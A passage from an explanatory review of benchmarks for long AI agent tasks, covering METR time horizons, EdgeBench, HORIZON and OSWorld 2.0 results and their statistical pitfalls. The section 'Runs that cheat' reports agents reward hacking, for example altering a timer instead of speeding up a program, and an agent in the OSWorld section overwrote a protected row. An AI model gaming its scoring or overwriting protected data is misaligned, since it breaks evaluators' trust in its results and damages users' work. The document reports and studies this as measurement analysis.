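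The choice of starting tasks may also exaggerate the effect of length. For the web and operating-system domains, Wang and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in every baseline run. This ensures that the short versions are solvable, but it can also select tasks on which the model was lucky. Part of the later drop in success may therefore be a return to the model's ordinary success rate on those tasks rather than an effect of length.

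### Comparing the drop with compounding

A rough check suggests that the longer robot tasks failed more often than compounding predicts. GPT-5-mini succeeded 92.6% of the time on the shortest tasks, then 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96.3% to 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7%. If GPT-5-mini had a 92.6% chance on each of five independent tasks, it would complete all five 68% of the time, a far smaller drop than the one observed. The samples are small (GPT-5-mini's percentages match 25, 11, 7 and 2 successes in 27 runs), but chance is unlikely to account for a difference of this size.

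One reason is that the combined tasks were not independent. The arms worked with the same three cubes, and an action in one subtask could interfere with the next. In one failed plan, the right arm picked up a cube and then went to grasp another without putting the first down. Each movement would have been reasonable in a separate task.

The model also had no chance to recover from a mistake, because it received the positions of the cubes and wrote the complete list of movements before the simulator carried any of them out. An agent that observed the table after each movement could have noticed the occupied gripper. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the model plans an interdependent sequence in one attempt than of how well it acts step by step.

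Wang and colleagues also found that the gap between the two models narrowed on web, operating-system and database tasks once success rates had collapsed. They take this to suggest that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. But any two models will look similar when both success rates are close to zero, and one of these models was a small version of GPT-5. In the running-sum experiment, the larger models in a family lasted longer, which suggests that size does help with simple execution.

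### The causes of HORIZON's failures

To find out why runs failed, Wang and colleagues had a language model read the log of each failed run and choose a main cause from seven categories:

- planning errors
- misunderstood instructions
- problems with the environment, including changes that the agent did not notice
- false assumptions
- forgetting a condition that was still in the context window
- losing information that no longer fitted there
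- accumulated errors from earlier steps

Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated judge's agreement with one human annotator was higher, at 0.84, on 40 of the 1,995 failures (about 2%). This suggests that the judge can apply one reading of the categories consistently, but another expert might have assigned many of the same failures differently.

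Planning errors were the most common cause of failure in every domain, accounting for 94.9% of robot failures, 79.3% of database failures and 74.9% of web failures. The high robot figure is to be expected, because the model only had to write a plan. Operating-system failures had more varied causes, with 36.7% due to planning, 25.9% to misunderstood instructions, 17.3% to the environment and 15.1% to memory limits.

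The two models also failed for different reasons. The judge attributed 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures to memory limits, compared with 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. It attributed 32.5% of Claude's failures to the environment. Some of this difference comes from the mix of tasks, because all the database and robot failures in this analysis came from GPT-5-mini. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but their detailed breakdowns are by domain and model, so they do not show how the causes change with length.

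Accumulated errors made up only 0.1% of operating-system failures and none elsewhere. This does not necessarily contradict the running-sum experiment, because the judge had to name one main cause and the step where the failure began. If a bad plan led to ten further mistakes, the run counted as a planning failure. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, instead classified each incorrect turn. Between 52% and 69% of failures, depending on the model, involved long-horizon errors, and the largest group was steps that were correct in themselves but used a wrong earlier result. Such errors differ from self-conditioning, where the model becomes more likely to make a new mistake.

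The two models tested in HORIZON are now old. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) offers some evidence on newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It asks models to write code for 3D worlds in which one event must physically trigger the next. On one group of tasks, Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell less when it ran in the Codex harness. Recent models therefore still struggle with long sequences, but the long and short sequences came from different tasks, so the longer ones may have been harder in other ways too.

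### More time on the same task

*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research team, keeps the task fixed and lengthens the run time. Its 134 tasks include software engineering, scientific analysis, mathematical proofs and games. The recorded human effort averages 57.2 hours per task, and agents get at least 12 hours for each one. They test their work locally and submit versions to a hidden grader, which returns scores or other feedback.

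The study covers about 38,000 hours of work by five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It records the best score that an agent has achieved so far and averages it across tasks. The resulting curves closely follow a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the agent's run time, S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the curve reaches half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. METR's curve for success against task length has the same mathematical form, but it falls, and its t is human working time.

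Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve, so extra time helped less and less. The log-sigmoid curve also fitted 28-hour runs by four models on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs by two models on 18 tasks.

### The task graph behind the curve

*EdgeBench* explains this shape by treating a task as a graph of small achievements, each worth part of the score. An achievement that the agent has unlocked can help it unlock neighbouring ones. A working test program, for instance, makes several later bugs easier to find. Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent has unlocked. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow near the end because little remains. If the helpful links are spread evenly enough through the graph, the rate of progress is proportional to both x and 1 − x:

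dx/du = βx(1 − x)

The variable u measures how far the agent has got through the task's levels of difficulty. The argument assumes that each equal increase in difficulty multiplies the amount the agent must search. Reaching the next level then takes several times as long as reaching the last, so u grows with the logarithm of time. Replacing u with log t and solving the equation gives

log(x / (1 − x)) = β log(t / t_mid)

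x(t) = 1 / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Multiplying x by S_max gives the curve fitted to the scores.

The close fit is weaker support for this theory than it appears. A best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging many tasks smooths out the plateaus and sudden jumps in individual runs. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. The researchers also fitted curves to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of each 12-hour run with a typical error below one point. This is a better test, but the average scores rose by only two to five points between hours six and twelve, so there was little left to predict.

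The researchers did not observe the proposed graphs directly either. They note that the law can fail when a task has strong bottlenecks. The Vienna trip has one, since the agent needs to know the meeting date before it can sensibly search for flights. On such a task, an agent might make no progress for hours and then finish quickly.

Other experiments provide firmer evidence that agents use what they learn during a run. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 after one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. In the running-sum experiment, by contrast, a history full of mistakes made performance worse. Feedback may explain the difference, because an *EdgeBench* agent learns which attempts failed and can return to its best version. On 42 tasks, expanding Opus 4.8's context window from 200,000 to a million tokens raised its score by 5.8 points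 after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve.

### The estimate that learning speed doubles every three months

*EdgeBench* defines learning speed as the number of points gained in two hours. To compare generations of models, the researchers selected 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.87 points on average. Learning speed grew roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trend fitted to the two best models at each release date shows it doubling about every three months.

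A larger share of later models' submissions improved on their best score, so their gains did not come only from submitting more often. But models with equal first attempts may still differ in prior knowledge, since a model may know a useful method that it applies only after its first idea fails. Some of the gain may therefore reflect better training or faster work rather than better learning from feedback. The trend also cannot continue indefinitely on these tasks, because a model that starts at about 7 points out of 100 can gain at most about 93. The study dates from July 2026 and does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

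*EdgeBench* leaves out tasks that depend mainly on vision, especially work through a graphical interface, and all its tasks provide feedback that an agent can use repeatedly. In one run, GPT-5.5 submitted 224 versions of its attempt to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. Only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 percentage points, but together those 27 helped raise it from 42.8 to 67.0. An agent booking the Vienna trip could not use repeated attempts in this way, because it could not keep buying tickets until it found the ones the manager wanted.

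## Task length measured in human working time

Human working time lets METR compare tasks as different as repairing a program and analyzing data. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post about the original study, suggests this should work because agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills needed for single steps.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

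METR begins with a collection of tasks. Its January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, all broadly related to software, such as writing a function or training a program to sort items into categories. Nguyen and Fithian explain that each task comes with instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that checks it. People and models work with the same set-up.

METR then times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts by multiplying their n times together and taking the nth root. If one engineer needs 30 minutes and another needs 2 hours, the task's length is 1 hour, whereas an ordinary average would be 75 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used a value supplied by an expert.

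Each model attempts the tasks several times, and the judging program marks every run as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task in minutes and p is the model's chance of success, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α describes how well the model does on a one-minute task, where log₂(t) is zero, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. When p is 0.5 the left side is 0, and when p is 0.8 it is log(4), so the two horizons are

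T50 = 2^(α/β)

T80 = 2^((α − log 4)/β)

Many of the tasks are variants of one another, and they fall into 79 families. METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the influence of a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

### A small example

Suppose a model attempts ten unrelated tasks at each of five lengths, once each.

| Human working time | Tasks passed | Success rate on the fitted curve |
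|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 9 of 10 | 92% |
| 16 min | 8 of 10 | 77% |
| 64 min | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 4 h 16 min | 2 of 10 | 23% |
| 17 h 4 min | 1 of 10 | 8% |

The best-fitting curve has α ≈ 3.59 and β ≈ 0.598. The 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes.

If the model passes two of the longest tasks instead of one, and everything else stays the same, the 50% horizon rises to 75 minutes but the 80% horizon falls to 11 minutes. The extra success flattens the whole curve, which lowers it at the short end. Changing the result of one run out of 50 raises the 50% horizon by about 17%, which helps explain why METR's estimates have wide margins of error.

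The logistic curve summarizes results, and METR has no theory of why success should follow it exactly. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats the curve as a convenient form that does not explain how a model's reasoning breaks down. The resulting horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and the kind of task.

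### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
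| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | too long for the suite to measure |

METR published the values down to Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. Its correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would put Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 16 minutes, still well inside its interval.

The upper limits grow faster than the estimates because the suite has few tasks that the newest models cannot do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the suite's hardest tasks, so METR could not set an upper limit on its ability with any confidence. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

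METR estimates the rate of progress by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. It doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method doesn't build in the exponential growth. But the estimated rate depends on which years and tasks METR includes.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
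|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (original results for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. Both suites show faster growth since 2024, so the acceleration probably doesn't come only from METR's choice of tasks, though part of it does. The January suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

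### Longer tasks in the November 2026 report

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that people had completed most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons in 8 hours or less, so the group needed longer ones. Its new suite, TH2, appeared in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and concluded that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

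The update also adds more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, reportedly doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is not a sign of further acceleration, because it falls between the doubling times METR calculated in January, which were 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023.

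A trend based on very long tasks relies heavily on estimates of how long those tasks would take people. If METR had overestimated all the longest tasks by a factor of two, the newest models would look one doubling, or about 3.6 months, more advanced than they are. If the overestimate also grew with task length, the trend would look faster than it is.

Nguyen and Fithian raised a related problem the month before. They thought it would be difficult to extend the method beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks then available. Even with reliable timings, they saw no reason to expect difficulty for models to keep rising with task length at the same steady rate. A 100-hour task might be barely harder than a 50-hour one if the extra time goes into more of the same work, but much harder if it goes into reconciling parts that conflict.

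### Tasks that need judgement

Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although second-hand accounts differ. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

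These results suggest a limit that has little to do with task length. Grading an argument doesn't take hundreds of dependent steps, so compounding errors are unlikely to explain the shortfall. Training is a likelier cause. Reinforcement learning works well in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes months to establish, as with the choice of a research direction. Long projects usually include a few decisions like that, and a model that gets one wrong can waste a week even if it executes every step well.

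A result of zero useful designs would also be easier to interpret if people had been given the same task, because METR's staff know exactly what they need and might reject most proposals from capable outsiders too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized claims about AI agents, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests. He was not surprised that the agents fell short on open-ended tasks, but he said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

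### Whose working time

One of the main objections to the series, made by Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, is that the people METR timed were an exceedingly small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. If the group is unrepresentative, every task could look shorter or longer than it would be for most engineers.

METR treats each task's length as an exact number, even when it comes from one or two successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, added the uncertainty in the human times to the calculation. The confidence intervals of the time horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

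Individual horizons were much less certain. People differ widely in speed, and if METR's engineers were all faster or slower than average by a typical amount, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours.

The doubling time can survive such an error because it depends only on ratios. If every task really takes c times as long as METR thinks, a horizon T becomes cT, and

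log₂(cT) = log₂(c) + log₂(T)

Every point on the logarithmic chart moves up or down by the same distance, and the slope of the line stays the same.

METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times, which biases the models' horizons downward. Suppose four engineers attempt a task and only the fastest finishes, in 2 hours. METR would record 2 hours, although a typical engineer would need longer or might never finish. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

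METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best engineers, and this bias could change the trend. If those engineers were twice as fast as the ones who did the one-hour tasks, tasks recorded as taking 8 hours would have taken the slower engineers 16. A model whose recorded horizon rose from one hour to 8 would have made four doublings in that time instead of three, so the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and asked METR for it.

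AI wrote nearly all the code for the post's analysis, which is public. The post's explanation for the stable trend is simple enough to check by hand, but it would be worth repeating the analysis to check the exact percentages.

The choice of baseline also affects what a horizon means to an employer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's horizons with much shorter ones from companies' own tasks, and notes that METR times people who are new to the work and that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as 10 hours on METR's scale could take an hour for the person who would otherwise do it.

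### Minutes as a measure of difficulty

Even perfect timings would leave the question of whether a task that takes people twice as long is harder for a model by a constant amount. METR's logistic curve assumes that it is. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f of it, which can bend but never fall:

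log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

All the models share f and β, and each has its own ability α. The shape of f therefore shows how a task's difficulty for models in general depends on the time it takes humans.

To check that the extra flexibility was worthwhile, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results in the fifth. Their two versions predicted better than the straight-line method on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, because these fall within the 2-to-30-minute range where difficulty hardly rises with task length. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original confidence intervals.

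Nguyen and Fithian also compared a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon. At every task length they examined, the second model was only slightly more likely to succeed.

This weakens claims about particular stretches of the chart more than claims about the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability α directly and rescaled it, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's straight-line method may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where its conversion into minutes is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they recommend publishing each horizon with charts that show how human time relates to difficulty. They also assume that the tasks represent real work and that the timings are meaningful. Witkin rejects both assumptions.

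### Is 50% too low a bar?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that completing half the tasks is an arbitrary and low standard for systems whose main weakness is reliability. Some commentators said Claude Mythos Preview had broken the chart when it reached the end of METR's scale. Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate. The model's 80% horizon was only a few hours, so the suite still had plenty of room to measure longer horizons at that level, and presumably more at 95%.

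One statistical reason to prefer a 50% success threshold is that METR's curves and Weibull curves agree in the middle of the range but diverge at very high success rates. METR also publishes 80% horizons. These are far shorter, but even Witkin accepts that they have grown at a similar rate, so the trend doesn't depend on using the 50% threshold.

Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on the cost of checking the work. Suppose an engineer would need w hours for a task and c hours to check the agent's result, and that she does the whole task herself if the agent has failed. Delegating takes her c + (1 − p)w hours on average, so it saves time when

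c < p × w

For an 8-hour task and a 50% chance of success, delegation saves time if she can check the result in less than 4 hours. If checking takes 30 minutes, she spends 4.5 hours on average instead of 8. This estimate leaves out the time she spends writing instructions, and it assumes that she catches every failure and that failures do no damage. The last assumption is false if, for example, the agent sends a wrong message to a client halfway through the job. Marcus's objection is strongest for work where mistakes can do this kind of damage.

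Marcus also suspects that much of the recent progress comes from code interpreters, checking tools and harnesses rather than the models alone. METR's results do not separate these contributions. When METR reran the same tasks on different evaluation software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. These changes lie within the confidence intervals and may be mostly chance. The rerun also does little to test Marcus's suspicion, because METR did not take the tools away.

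### Runs that cheat

Automatic scoring can reward an agent for something other than the intended work. For example, an agent asked to make a program faster might alter the timer instead, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's January revision removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to exploit in this way.

Scoring runs in which the model cheats has become a bigger problem as models have become more capable. METR's estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, was reportedly 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored these runs. The estimate falls if they count as failures and rises if they count as successes. Testers can also discard them, but that removes the tasks on which the model was most likely to cheat, which may be the ones it could not solve without cheating.

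The estimates range from 11 to 270 hours depending on the scoring rule, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that equals about a year and a half of apparent progress. The two higher estimates are also far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considers its older suite reliable. For someone who wants the work done, it is sensible to count cheating as failure, because altering a program's timer does not make the program faster.

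### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

An honest solution can pass every test and still be unusable. METR examined this with SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software projects. An agent proposes a change to the code, which counts as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. Maintainers of such projects rejected about half of the passing changes, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary. They objected to the code's quality and to violations of the projects' conventions.

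Such a rejection rate could leave a model with no 50% time horizon. In the small example above, the fitted curve gives the model a success rate of about 92% on 4-minute tasks. If reviewers rejected half of the passing answers at every length, that rate would fall to 46%. The model would have to pass every test to reach 50%, and a logistic curve never reaches 100%.

The loss is probably smaller in practice. Maintainers also reject or send back many changes written by human programmers, so a fair comparison would have them judge human and AI changes without knowing who wrote them. A programmer also usually gets comments and a chance to revise. Some problems that lead to rejection, such as a badly named variable, take a minute to fix, while others require someone to redo the work. The SWE-bench result shows that passing a test is weak evidence that the work is finished, but it doesn't provide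 a general factor for converting test pass rates into rates of finished work.

The gap may matter more for long projects than for short ones. An agent that writes working but disorganized code early in a project has to build on that code later, and a test that ends before then would not measure the difficulty this causes.

### Clean tasks and connected work

Most of METR's tasks lack the features that make the Vienna trip difficult. Witkin lists several of these, drawn from METR's own paper. The tasks involve no other people or agents whose plans might change. Few require the agent to make efficient use of a limited resource, such as a budget, and very few carry a severe penalty for a single mistake, as buying a non-refundable ticket can. Automatic scoring also restricts the form of the answer, so the agent needs less judgement about what a good result would be.

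METR's benchmark provides real information about self-contained software work. The time humans need for a task is a good predictor of model success over most of the range, and successive models have completed longer tasks under broadly the same rules. Witkin therefore overstates his case when he writes that it is hard to say what anyone can learn of substance from the benchmark. He also concludes that it shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers, and he is right that the series cannot answer that question by itself.

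Realistic complications might lower every model's horizon by a similar factor, which would leave the trend intact, as a uniform timing error would. But if newer models improved mainly at tasks with automatic scoring, as reinforcement learning on checkable answers might cause, the horizon on clean tasks would grow faster than the horizon on tasks with interdependent parts. METR's results on judgement tasks are consistent with this, but they do not measure how fast models are improving at such tasks.

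Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR tried its method on questions about videos and found only a weak relation between the time people needed and the models' success. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such work, a 16-hour horizon on METR's suite does not mean that the model can do half of the jobs that take a person two working days.

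## Benchmarks of long computer work with linked parts

Most tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, but other researchers have built benchmarks from work whose parts depend on one another. An early one, TheAgentCompany (2024), placed agents in a simulated software company where they had to use internal websites, write code and message colleagues. The best agent at launch completed about a quarter of the tasks. The Remote Labor Index (2025) uses projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and the best agent at launch did acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Both figures come from models that are now old.

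### What the agents have to do

*OSWorld 2.0* tests agents on a desktop computer with office programs, specialist software and 31 simulated websites, including e-mail and banking. About two thirds of its 108 tasks require at least two applications. In one task, the agent processes purchase requests and adds the approved ones to a workbook. While it is reading one request, a new chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and vendor limits again. The agent has to revise its earlier decisions without overwriting a protected row.

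Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, test agents in a terminal, where they type commands instead of clicking. The 46 tasks include repairing scientific software, reproducing published experiments and playing long games. In one task, the agent acts as outside counsel in four legal matters, with about 600 documents to consult and 70 stages to work through. The score for a task is a weighted average of the scores for its K parts:

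R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here r₁ is the score on the first part, from 0 to 1, and w₁ is its weight. An agent passes a task if R is at least 0.95. Li and colleagues also report how often agents fully complete a task (R = 1).

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 programming projects that average 104 files and more than 15,000 lines of code. An agent has to meet every new requirement without breaking anything that already works. *AgencyBench* (2026) has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, and the result of each task affects later tasks in the same scenario. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku in five stages, adding features to its earlier code each time.

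| Benchmark | Human time per task | Agent's work per run |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | median about 1.6 hours | 318 tool calls (Claude Opus 4.7, one call per step) |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | no figure | 239 turns, 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes on average |
| LongCLI-Bench | over 1,000 minutes on average | 9 to 30 minutes on average, depending on the agent |

These benchmarks have weaker human baselines than METR's suite. Two annotators completed each OSWorld 2.0 task while checking it, which shows that people can do the tasks but not how often a typical worker would succeed on the first attempt. Every Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench task has a reference solution that earns full marks, which likewise shows only that the task is solvable. OSWorld-Human (2025) gives the most direct comparison of human and agent step counts, but only for the short tasks of the original OSWorld. It found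 that the leading agents of the time took about 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people needed.

The designers also chose tasks that agents found hard. Feng and colleagues ran Codex on 958 university assignments and dropped the ones it handled well. Li and colleagues repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on their tasks, adjusting them until they were difficult for the model but still solvable. Low scores at launch partly reflect these choices. Comparing models on the same tasks is more informative than looking at any one score.

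### Human time and agent difficulty

Agents did worse on longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0's launch tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

However, agents struggled with many tasks that people finish quickly. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, meaning that five models averaged less than 30% partial credit. Only 11% were easy, with an average above 70%. One reason is that some tasks need quick reactions or close visual checking. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the screen. The agent takes a screenshot and works out where the close button is, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A person closes the advertisement easily. Human working time is therefore a less complete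 guide to difficulty here than on METR's software tasks.

### Scores for newer models

The best score on OSWorld 2.0 has more than doubled since June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) tested newer models on the August version of the tasks, using its own interface, which lets agents combine code with visual control. GPT-6 Astra completed 32.4% and Claude Opus 5 35.2%. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) cites higher scores from Anthropic of 42.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 48.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic used revised task files and a different harness configuration, which may account for part of the increase.

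Smaller models can do well on short desktop tasks and still fail almost all the long ones. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that completed 80.5% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified, about three percentage points below Claude Opus 4.8. On OSWorld 2.0, with a limit of 150 steps, it completed 3 of 108 tasks (2.8%). Size does not fully explain the low scores, since *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% for a model with more than a trillion parameters, far below the scores of the newest Claude models.

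*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) repaired faults in the original 46 tasks, added 31 more and raised the time limit from 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-6 Astra passed 48.1% of the 77 tasks. The best score on the first version was 28.3%, by Grok 4.5.

Most of this apparent progress comes from the added tasks. Thirty of them ask the agent to recreate a program from examples of its behaviour, without seeing its code. Astra passed 24 of these 30 but only 13 of the other 47, or 28%, which is no better than Grok 4.5's score on the first version. Conditions were probably also easier in the second version, since GPT-5.6 Sol passed 14 of its 47 comparable tasks, up from 7 of 46 in the first. Astra's overall score of 48.1% is therefore good evidence that it can work out how an unseen program behaves, but weak evidence of progress on the original kinds of work.

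The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also measures performance on long sequences with a 32-step cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. An earlier model completed 16 steps on average, while Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in later tests. With only ten attempts each time, the improvement could easily be chance.

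### Two impressions of the same system

Agents appear much more capable when they are scored on partial credit than on full completion. *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests computer work where several agents can interfere with one another, shows the same gap as the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | System | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, launch version | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
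| OSWorld 2.0, August version | GPT-6 Astra | 32.4% | 72.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, August version | Claude Opus 5 | 35.2% | 72.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0, later revision | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.8% | 80.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, later revision | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.7% | 81.8% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.9% | 69% |
| CLASHarness | GPT-6 Astra | 28.7% | 66.8% |
| LongCLI-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.7% | 50.7% |

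Claude Opus 5.5 earns about 80% partial credit on OSWorld 2.0 but fully completes fewer than half of the tasks. If a completed task earns 100% partial credit, Opus 5.5 averaged about 65% on the tasks it did not complete. Someone who delegates such a task still has to find out which part is wrong, and may have to redo correct work that depends on that part.

Opus 5.5's failed checks are concentrated in some of the tasks. OSWorld 2.0 launched with about 27 checks per task. If the model had an independent 81.8% chance of passing each one, it would complete fewer than one task in 200, but it completes nearly half.

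Systems can also rank differently on the two measures. In the launch tests, when both could make several tool calls at once, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% versus 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% versus 18.2%). The table shows the same reversal between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, although they differ by only three fully completed tasks.

In *CLASHarness*, GPT-6 Astra fully completed 35.2% of easy tasks and 28.1% of medium ones. Its partial-credit scores were 68.9% and 70.1%, a difference within the margin of error, so partial credit did not reflect the greater difficulty of finishing the medium tasks.

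Partial credit is most useful for weak systems. In the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 10 of the 17 models completed no task fully, but their average scores still distinguished those that made some progress from those that achieved almost nothing. There were also 90 near misses, with scores from 0.75 up to 0.95, and 50 passes.

The gap between pass-or-fail and partial-credit scores depends on how designers award credit. On the 30 program-recreation tasks in Li and colleagues' second version, the average score was 22.1% under pass-or-fail scoring and 65.3% with partial credit. If the designers had given less credit for the early stages, the same runs would have received a lower partial-credit score.

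### Lost state

In a long task, an agent has to keep track of its instructions, its decisions and the current condition of its files and accounts. Researchers call this information the state. The models tested when OSWorld 2.0 launched did worst on tasks where they had to infer missing information, track many items, reconcile conflicting sources or respond to changes.

Two agents made different mistakes on the purchase-order task. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote the protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the workbook but missed one employee's Salesforce approval. An agent that reads later messages must also apply them to decisions it has already made.

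Agents can also lose information they once had. In the expense-claim task, Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence correctly but submitted the claim with some daily allowances and attachments wrong. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes such failures to agents keeping important details only in their compressed reasoning. A list of requirements in a separate file would survive compaction, but the agent would still have to reread and update it. Memory failures also occurred in HORIZON's controlled tests, though planning errors were more common.

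Agents less often lose work they have finished. In the second Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues checked progress every 30 minutes. In 65 of 1,145 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. These drops were mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a good position. In most other work, agents stalled or worked too slowly more often than they lost progress.

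### Parts that fit badly together

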